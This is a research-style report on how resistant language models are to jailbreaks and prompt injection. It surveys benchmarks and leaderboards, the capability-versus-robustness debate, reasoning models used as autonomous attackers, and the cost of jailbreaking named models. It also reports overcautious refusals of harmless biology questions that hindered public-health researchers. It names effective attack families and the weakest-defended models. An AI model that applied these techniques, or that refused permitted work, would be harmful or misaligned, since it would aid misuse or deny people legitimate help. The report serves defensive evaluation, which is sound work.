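The benchmark measures how much known attacks worsen a model's behaviour. The testers send each of 264 harmful requests to the model as it stands, then again in disguised form, and a judge decides whether each answer breaks the same safety standard. The main score is

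Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

A model that gives unsafe answers to 5% of plain requests and 25% of disguised ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Unlike a simple attack success rate (ASR), this gap distinguishes a model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks from one that answers many harmful requests without them. But a model that gives unsafe answers to half of all requests, disguised or not, has a gap of zero, so the gap should be reported with the rate for plain requests.

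Across all eight models, the 11 attacks that counted raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for requests that models almost always refuse when asked plainly. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. Role-play and ready-made templates, among the oldest kinds of jailbreak, were the most effective, with an average rate of 35.7%. Encoding tricks and small changes to the text had rates of 12% to 15%.

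An earlier edition, version 0.5, reported an average gap of 19.8 points for text models, so the gap appears to have fallen by more than half. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The choice of models alone could account for the fall. In the new edition, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero.

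Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. They may have recognised the disguises as jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the requests, or given disguised answers that the judge couldn't read. The choice of requests may also have contributed, since the testers selected ones that at least two of 12 models, possibly including some of those tested, had answered unsafely when asked plainly.

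The judge's accuracy is also in doubt. On a sample that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its false-alarm rate on the benchmark itself must have been lower, because otherwise it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, about twice the share it did flag. Maple and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate for the benchmark. They plan to improve the judge, the sample of requests and the choice of models in the next edition. These changes are sensible, but unless MLCommons also retests some of the old models with the new version, the two editions won't form a series either.

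### Developers' own scores

Each comparison that Anthropic and OpenAI have published uses a different test, so their scores are hard to combine into a trend. Developers can test every release with the same private attacks, which ought to make a trend easier to see.

| Comparison | Score | Earlier or undefended | Later or defended | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: without and with classifiers | Automated attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% | Starting point |
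| Anthropic, 2026: old and new classifier designs | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | 18.7 | 5.1 | Human attackers and a new definition of success; the guarded models also differed |
| OpenAI, 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreak requests the model refused | 59% | 91.5% | Another company, cybersecurity only, and refusals by the model alone |

Each row shows an improvement, but the rows can't be combined into a single trend. Only OpenAI's row compares two successive models on the same test. The share of requests the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, but OpenAI chose the attacks and could have used similar ones in training. The scores would be much more informative if OpenAI ran the same test on its next few models and let outsiders check the attacks.

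### From old attacks to new ones

A falling success rate for known attacks may mean only that developers have blocked those attacks, not that their models have become better at recognising harmful requests in general.

If developers mainly blocked known attacks one at a time, the success rates of the oldest attacks should have fallen the most. In a rough check using the survey by Xu and colleagues, the average ASR of five attacks from 2023 fell from 64% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 31% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that of seven attacks from 2024 fell from 55% to 17%. The older attacks' average fell proportionally less, but only because of the one attack that reached 79.5% on Claude. Without it, each group's average fell by about 69%. This gives some support to a general improvement, but all 12 attacks were public before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so Anthropic could have trained the model to resist any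 of them.

A better test would use attacks that researchers invented after both models were released. If the newer model also resisted those better, its resistance would extend beyond the attacks its developer had seen. None of these studies makes that comparison.

Franco's results come closest, because he used both fixed disguises and attacks that write new prompts for each target. About 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises, such as ciphers and standard role-play texts, produced 80 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 17 of Fable 5. The tree search, a method from 2023, produced 667 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 393 of Fable 5 from a sixth as many attempts. It still works three years later because it writes new prompts each time.

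Old attacks now work less often, which is good evidence that someone who copies a published prompt will rarely succeed against the best-defended models. It is much weaker evidence that those models will stop an attacker who can write new prompts or run a program that does. Fable 5 was almost five times as hard to jailbreak as Opus 4.8 when tested with fixed disguises, but less than twice as hard when tested with the tree search.

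## Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

Newer models are more capable than older ones, and developers have also put more work into defending them. If greater capability by itself made models harder to jailbreak, jailbreaking would keep getting harder as AI improved, even if developers didn't increase their work on defences, whereas if resistance came only from that work, it would increase only where developers did it.

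Greater capability could make a model harder or easier to jailbreak. A more capable model should be better at working out the purpose of a disguised request and at applying its developer's rules. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people thought slightly smarter models might understand the situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers from them. But a more capable model can understand disguised requests that a weaker one couldn't decode. UK AISI points out that this can make a system easier to attack if its other safeguards don't improve as well. For example, an attacker could talk to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

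### Attackers and targets of different ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models. They measured the general capability of attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, retrained so that they wouldn't refuse to take part, and the 29 targets included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of more than 600 pairs, the attacker tried to get answers to 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers used four automated attack methods, though not all four on every pair, and kept the result of the most successful one.

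More capable models were better attackers. A model's average attack success rate (ASR) across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. More capable models were also harder targets. The highest ASR any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's exam score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore modelled success against a given target as a function of the gap between the two scores:

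gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a rise from 89% to 99% on the exam is much larger than a rise from 20% to 30%. The constant k sets how strongly the gap affects the ASR, and b sets the ASR when attacker and target are equal. Converted back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, with an ASR near 100% for an attacker far ahead of its target and near zero for one far behind.

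The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. If attacker and target both score 60%, the gap is zero, so logit(ASR) is −0.79 and the ASR is about 31%. If the target scores 80% instead, the gap is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98, so logit(ASR) is 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49 and the ASR is about 8%.

### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues then used the formula to forecast how a human red-teamer would do against future models. They assumed the human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and wouldn't improve. The table compares the formula's predictions for this human with those for an attacking model that always scores the same as its target.

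| Target's exam score | ASR of the human | ASR of an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 30% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |

According to these figures, human red-teaming loses most of its effect as models pass human level on the exam, and developers would then have to rely on AI attackers to find weaknesses.

The direction of the forecast is plausible, but the numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The best attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam, so the researchers could not test a target that scores 80% against a higher-scoring attacker. An exam score is also an odd way to measure red-teaming skill. Even among the attacking models, success correlated more closely with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering, and the researchers suspect that persuasiveness matters. Human red-teamers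 also try a trick that worked on one request on the next, which none of the four methods does. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they found that a stronger attack method shifts the whole curve in the attacker's favour. AISI's experts could still jailbreak GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any target in this study.

A bigger problem is that developers' safety work has improved alongside capability, which makes it hard to tell whether capability itself protects a model. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure that work directly, for example by the amount of computing used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it, so they used a target's exam score as a stand-in for its defences as well as its capability. A falling curve could therefore mean that smarter models resist better, or that the companies with the smartest models also train them more thoroughly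 to refuse.

Four early Llama models show how much training can matter. Llama 3 8B and the three Llama 2 models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, and the researchers left them out of the forecast because they fit the curve so poorly. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B had apparently been trained on attacks (adversarial training). Meta's later Llama models were more capable but returned to the general trend, without the older models' unusual resistance.

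Some evidence suggests that the curve isn't just an accident of the models chosen. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to the Qwen2.5 models alone, which come from one developer and probably had similar safety training, and it closely predicted the results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI. That test covers only the lower part of the curve, because the closed models were all more capable than every attacker. The trend also held for one of the attack methods on ClearHarm, the set of requests with no innocent use.

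### The competition on attacking AI agents

AISI reached a more pessimistic conclusion from data on human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition that AISI sponsored and the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models.

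AISI compared the models' vulnerability to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097. R² measures how much better a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another than simply guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of the average)

A value of 1 means that the line predicts perfectly, and 0 means that it predicts no better than the average. The value here is 0.097, so capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Using a model's GPQA score to predict its ASR reduces the typical error by only about 5% compared with ignoring the score. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but Davies contrasts these small differences with the fortyfold rise in expert effort, which he attributes to targeted investment by companies.

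Comparing pairs of models also suggests that capability alone doesn't determine robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

With 19 models, a standard confidence interval around an R² of 0.097 runs from zero to about 0.45, so the data don't rule out a moderate effect of capability. The attacks also included more than jailbreaks. Some participants attacked directly, acting as a hostile user in a chat, and succeeded 5.7% of the time. Others attacked indirectly, using prompt injection through outside material, and succeeded 27.1% of the time. Recognising that a user wants something harmful is a different skill from ignoring an instruction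 in an email, and a single R² for both can't show whether capability helps more with one of them.

Two later studies also found weak relationships, but both tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition with 13 newer models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks and found a correlation of −0.28 between MMLU-Pro scores and ASR (R² of about 0.08). These results make it more likely that capability does little to protect models against injected instructions, but they provide almost no evidence about chat jailbreaks.

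### How both findings can be true

Panfilov and colleagues' formula uses the capability gap between attacker and target, while AISI's comparison looks only at the target's capability. A model's capability can matter a great deal against a particular attacker but poorly predict how well the model resists many attackers of varying ability, some of them highly skilled.

That is only part of the explanation, because Panfilov and colleagues also compared each target's capability with the highest ASR any attacker achieved against it. This is much closer to AISI's comparison, yet it gave an R² of 0.83. They excluded the four early Llama models, which raises the figure, but the range of models probably matters more. Their targets ran from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to o3, whereas the competition used only leading models, which differ much less in ability.

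A narrower range of capability lowers R² even when the underlying relationship is the same. With an R² of 0.83, the variation due to capability is almost five times the remaining variation. If the spread of capability were a quarter as large and nothing else changed, the variation due to capability would be a sixteenth as large, and R² would drop to about 0.23. So capability may explain much of the difference between a tiny model and a flagship but little of the difference between two flagships. The competition is therefore more relevant to whether the next flagship will be harder to jailbreak than the last, even though its attacks were broader.

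The gap Davies found between biology and other harmful content is stronger evidence that investment matters. His team attacked the same model in both cases, so its general capability can't explain the difference.

Attackers also get new models. The human in the forecast falls behind because the forecast holds his ability fixed, but the last column of the table stays at 31% because the attacking model improves as fast as its target. Attackers can't freely retrain the best closed models, but AISI cites estimates that open-weight models trail them by only four to eight months. If an open-weight attacker always had half its target's odds on the exam (for example, 67% against 80%, or 82% against 90%), the formula would give a constant ASR of about 12%, so jailbreaking would get no harder even as both models became more capable each year.

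### AI models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested how well reasoning models can jailbreak other models without human help. Four reasoning models each received a single set of instructions, then held ten-turn conversations with nine widely used target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Judges scored the targets' answers for harm, and only answers with the highest score counted as jailbreaks.

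The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target produced a jailbreak. The chance that a given attacker breaks a given target is much lower. The results for individual models, which also count a request as broken if any one combination succeeded, are more informative:

| Model | Role | Requests jailbroken |
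|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

Reasoning seems to have made the attackers much more effective. When the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, only four of the targets' 900 answers received the highest score. But Qwen3 235B, which does reason, also did badly because it often revealed its tactics to the target or confused its own role with the target's. High general capability therefore doesn't guarantee skill at attacking, which is a weakness of any formula that uses an exam score to measure both.

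Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models makes it easier to break the safeguards of earlier ones. Their experiment supports part of this claim by showing that anyone with access to a suitable reasoning model can automate work that used to need a skilled person. But the attacks don't always succeed. All four attackers together got maximally harmful answers from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70 requests. When the researchers added a standing safety reminder to every message a target received, the average of the highest harm scores in DeepSeek-R1's conversations fell from 4.0 to 2.6 out of 5.

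Attackers don't need a very capable model if they have a small one trained for jailbreaking. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attacking models with one billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues concede that their formula may miss such cases, but add that specially trained attackers often do poorly against newer targets. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that in tests for OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, attacking models succeeded more often when they had more computing power.

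### Larger models and longer reasoning

Comparing models of different sizes from one family is a cleaner test of capability, because their developer probably trained them in similar ways. In *JailBound* (2026), resistance didn't rise steadily with size in any of three such families. In each family, a mid-sized model had the highest attack success rate (ASR). These models had 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma.

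One possible reason is that a very small model fails to give a useful harmful answer even when it complies, and a judge counts that as a failed attack. A medium-sized model can answer competently but is still easy to fool, and a large one is better at recognising what the attacker wants. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that weak models were too incompetent to cause harm and that strong ones refused more consistently. If this is right, making a small model more capable could at first raise its ASR.

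Letting a model reason for longer before answering is another way to get more capability from it, but this has had mixed effects on jailbreak resistance. In Conley and Chang's tests, switching on reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to jailbreak over several turns. In the agent competition, switching it on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

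*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) explains such differences with the hypothesis that extra reasoning helps more when an attack resembles something in the model's training data. Extra reasoning would then add the most robustness to models that are already robust. A model that has learned to handle similar attacks can use the extra time to apply its rules, but a model without that training may reason its way to the wrong answer, so extra reasoning can't replace earlier defence work.

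Longer reasoning can also make models easier to attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made smaller open models more resistant to prompt injection and to attempts to extract secrets when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning, but less robust when the attacker could. A likely cause is that a model may write down forbidden material while deciding whether to refuse, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunities to do so. Developers of closed models can hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

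Capability also affects what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests, heavy disguises made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, so even a successful jailbreak produced less useful answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that this protection weakens as models improve. Under almost every jailbreak tested, more capable models lost no more of their ability than less capable ones. The losses from complex ciphers shrank gradually as capability rose, while the losses from other kinds of jailbreak were close to zero in every model more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. A new model could therefore be harder to jailbreak than its predecessor but more dangerous once jailbroken.

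### What each account predicts

If capability itself protects models, the next generation should be harder for the same people to jailbreak, even without new safeguards. In Panfilov and colleagues' formula, doubling a target's odds on the exam, for example from 80% to 89%, divides a fixed attacker's odds of success by about 3.3. AI attackers that improve at the same pace should do about as well as they do now. Each strong new open-weight model should make the chat models already in use easier to jailbreak, so the researchers want developers to retest old systems whenever such a model comes out.

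If resistance to jailbreaks depends on investment in safeguards, a more capable model with the same safeguards should be about as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor. Resistance should improve mainly in the subjects a developer has chosen to defend, and it should continue to vary widely among equally capable models from different companies. A developer that cut back on safety work could release a model that is both its most capable and its easiest to jailbreak.

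The results for the newest models don't yet show which of these predictions is right, because developers changed the models and their defences together. OpenAI improved both between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic narrowed its safety margin between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer could settle much of the question by giving two models of very different capability the same safety training, leaving off the classifiers, and having the same red team attack both. If the red team needed much longer to jailbreak the more capable model, future models would get somewhat harder to jailbreak even without further work on defences.

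## How resistance differs by developer, subject and access to weights

Models released at about the same time differ widely in resistance, as we would expect if resistance comes mainly from the work developers put into safeguards. In Davies's timings at UK AISI, jailbreaking took 30 minutes on one developer's model and five hours on another's, about a tenfold difference. On a single model, it took five hours for biology requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, about a thirtyfold difference. Between the two systems that AISI compared, the time rose fortyfold.

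The choice of model and subject can therefore affect the result about as much as the largest reported improvement. A tester might attack a well-defended model on biology one year and another company's model on fraud the next. He could then conclude that jailbreaking had become much easier, even if both companies had improved their safeguards in the meantime.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard names the companies, which Davies doesn't. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with whatever filters each company applied to outside developers' use of its model.

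The researchers' toolkit has 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone, for example by presenting the request as part of a document to complete. Another 21 add something persuasive, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Most of the techniques come from papers, code repositories and online forums, but the researchers rewrote them because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate in public. Besides the 1,000 random combinations, they tested 500 that an experienced red-teamer built from techniques that tend to work.

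The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half state a harmful purpose openly. If an attack passed two shorter tests in a subject, the researchers tried it on all 72 requests and called it universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

| Result | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
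|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak in the random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one subject. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks qualified, compared with 6% of the random ones. Someone with similar experience would usually succeed on the first or second attack, so a random search makes Grok 4.5 look harder to jailbreak than it is for a skilled person.

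Timm and colleagues also tested the previous flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so this test can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI improved between generations. xAI's results varied by subject. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four subjects Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

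The same four companies ranked in a similar order when Conley and Chang ran multi-turn attacks for Cisco, although the attacks were different and the models older. Among the four, Anthropic's models did best and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, though with reasoning switched on it did better than Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks succeeded least often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, about 8% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). FAR.AI didn't test Amazon's models.

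### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. Timm and colleagues divided the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost of finding the first.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
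| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, as did every variation of the settings that the researchers tried. But the two methods rank the subjects differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls cybersecurity Grok 4.5's weakest subject because jailbreaks in it cost only $24 on average. Yet cybersecurity had the highest estimated cost for a first jailbreak of the four subjects in which the random search succeeded. Many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks were probably near-duplicates or barely passed the 75% threshold, since both raise the estimate.

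The same post exaggerates what an attacker can get for $58. It describes an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biology jailbreak of that model.

The figure of $14,200 is a lower bound, not an estimate. If a share q of all possible attacks were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none is

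(1 − q)^1,000

If 0.3% of attacks worked, there would be about a 5% chance that the search found none of them. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three attacks in 1,000 would work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. They give the same bound for every model and subject in which the search failed, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether Grok 4.5 resists biology attacks as well as either of them.

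In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be. It leaves out adaptive attacks, which AISI's experts used to break both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for confirming that a safeguard is strong.

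FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, is based on this distinction. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent anyone from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through these techniques or easily discovered combinations of them. Timm and colleagues argue that the demand is modest because the attacks are known and other companies already use defences that stop them. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, adding independent input and output filters, training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions over the user's, and testing combinations of attacks. But a developer could also meet the standard by training its model against these 67 techniques, which might do little against new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change.

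The leaderboard's results may also be out of date for the weaker companies. Grok 4.7, a later model, ranks third in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by the security vendor F5 Labs. That ranking uses a composite score rather than a count of universal jailbreaks, so it is only weak evidence that xAI has improved.

### Why developers defend biology better

UK AISI gives two reasons why resistance varies by subject. Some safeguards, such as a classifier trained to spot questions about biological weapons, cover only one subject. Developers can also block a subject more strictly if it has few harmless uses. Suppose that one request in 1,000 concerns dangerous microbes and one in ten concerns computer code. A developer would lose 0.1% of its traffic by blocking every request about dangerous microbes, but 10%, including many of its paying customers, by blocking every request about code.

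Even in biology, strict blocking can hinder legitimate work. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers need the answers.

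Harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones in some subjects than in others. When Timm and colleagues asked specialists to review their technical requests, the reviewers largely agreed about biology but often disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial ones. A developer that trains a classifier on examples labelled by such specialists would have the same difficulty. Disagreement doesn't explain the cybersecurity results, however, because the reviewers agreed about those requests too and both weaker models still failed on them.

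Some of biology's apparent resistance on the leaderboard may come from errors by the automatic judge. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 33% of successful biology jailbreaks but only 11% of successful cybersecurity ones. If it missed a third at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The effect can't always be that large, because the judge accepted ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. It probably misses fewer answers when a jailbreak works very well. But it still makes biology look somewhat safer than it is, so AISI's timings, which don't depend on this judge, are better evidence that biology is harder to jailbreak.

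### How much biology each developer blocks

A model can resist jailbreaks and still answer questions that outsiders think it should refuse. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risks, uses BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by biologists, to compare models. The prompts cover topics that SecureBio would restrict for everyone, topics it would open only to verified researchers, and topics it would open to anyone.

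In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts. SecureBio ran this test after the model's limited release in June 2026. A few weeks later, Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak for it.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. BioTIER shows which answers a developer lets its model give, while a jailbreak test shows how hard it is to get answers the developer meant to block. OpenAI may forbid less than SecureBio would, and an answer that OpenAI never meant to block isn't a jailbreak. But this distinction does little to protect the public, because anyone can get such an answer just by asking.

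Anthropic has blocked far more harmless biology prompts than OpenAI. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio's report of November 2026, found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November, when the figure rose to about 57%. Some of these prompts are close to dangerous, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly all the safe prompts in its own test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same result in FAR.AI's table, but the two companies seem to accept very different numbers of false positives in biology.

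SecureBio began repeating the test regularly because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' scores were steady between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but the Anthropic model's score jumped, which shows that a developer can change a model's safeguards without releasing a new model. Test results may therefore be out of date within a month.

### Chemical and biological safeguards under repeated attack

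Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers many more models than FAR.AI's leaderboard. For 54 models, it gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt, in a single prompt or a conversation, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. These are the scores of three models from November:

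| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, the reverse of what Timm and colleagues found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So biology isn't always harder to jailbreak than chemistry. But the models, requests and attacks all differ between the tests, so the results don't show that biology has become the weaker subject.

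These low rates apply to a single attempt. iAfrica, summarizing TechCrunch's reporting, says the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figures. If every try had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten tries at a biology request would succeed 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real tries aren't independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

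Gray Swan scores prompt injection separately from jailbreaks, and a company that does well on one may not do well on the other. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best prompt-injection scores, but its Gemini 4 Neon did worse than both OpenAI models on chemical and biological jailbreaks.

### Why open-weight models have gained least

Most of the recent progress depends on the developer running the model itself, because the developer can then put classifiers around the model, watch for suspicious accounts and block a jailbreak after somebody reports it. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, and the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Unlike those safeguards, refusal training stays with the model, but users can cheaply remove it by retraining.

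AISI reports much less progress on safeguards for open-weight models, even in experimental academic work. Its experts broke these models much faster than well-defended closed models, and in about the same time as less well-defended closed ones. Developers who keep their weights closed can build good safeguards, but not all of them have done so.

Removing dangerous material from the training data might be a more lasting defence, because the model would never learn it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material instead of only getting it to answer. AISI has seen early evidence that this can block some harmful abilities and leave useful ones intact, but says it isn't clear how precise or effective it would be in practice.

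Jailbreak tests of open-weight models still matter because many people use these models through a hosting company and can't alter the weights. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter says a company hosting such a model wants to know how well it behaves by default. Help Net Security reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest of 24 models to attack, and 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest. Gray Swan's competitions collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these rates may cover both.

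Access also affects how well closed models resist jailbreaks. AISI warns that a developer can weaken its own safeguards by letting customers retrain a model or use it without some of the filters. In tests described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked the model to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in a similar test before its own release. Versions with the full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A newer model's own refusals can therefore be weaker than its predecessor's without users of the finished product noticing a difference.

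### The weakest-model argument

FAR.AI concludes that public safety depends on the weakest capable model attackers can reach, because an attacker who gets a refusal from one company's model will probably try another's. In the random search, the lowest average cost of a jailbreak among the four models was $58, for xAI's model. That minimum would not change if Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to jailbreak. If xAI alone improved its model to match theirs, the minimum would rise to $278, the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

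By this argument, the important trend is in the weakest model. Outside biology, FAR.AI's results give little reason for optimism, because Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3. In biology, the argument has less force for these four models, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them, but it still applies to open-weight models.

FAR.AI acknowledges that trying several models carries some risk for the attacker, who may give up or be noticed by a company's security staff before finding a weak one. That risk depends partly on whether companies share what they see, since four suspicious requests are harder to notice when each goes to a different company.

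AISI accepts that nobody can keep every capable system well defended, but argues that strong safeguards on the best systems provide an "adaptation buffer", meaning time to prepare. Attackers can switch to a weaker model, but it may not be able to do what they want. If a dangerous ability first appears in a well-defended closed model, the buffer might last four to eight months, which is how far open models trail closed ones. There is almost no buffer if that closed model costs $58 to jailbreak.

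GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four tests of biological knowledge, so an attacker who switched to an older model would have lost some capability. But it also outscored every human expert on all four tests, as OpenAI's earlier models had done. Better safeguards on the newest model would therefore do little to delay someone who needs only expert-level answers to questions like these, because older models could already provide them.

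## How serious a jailbreak must be to count

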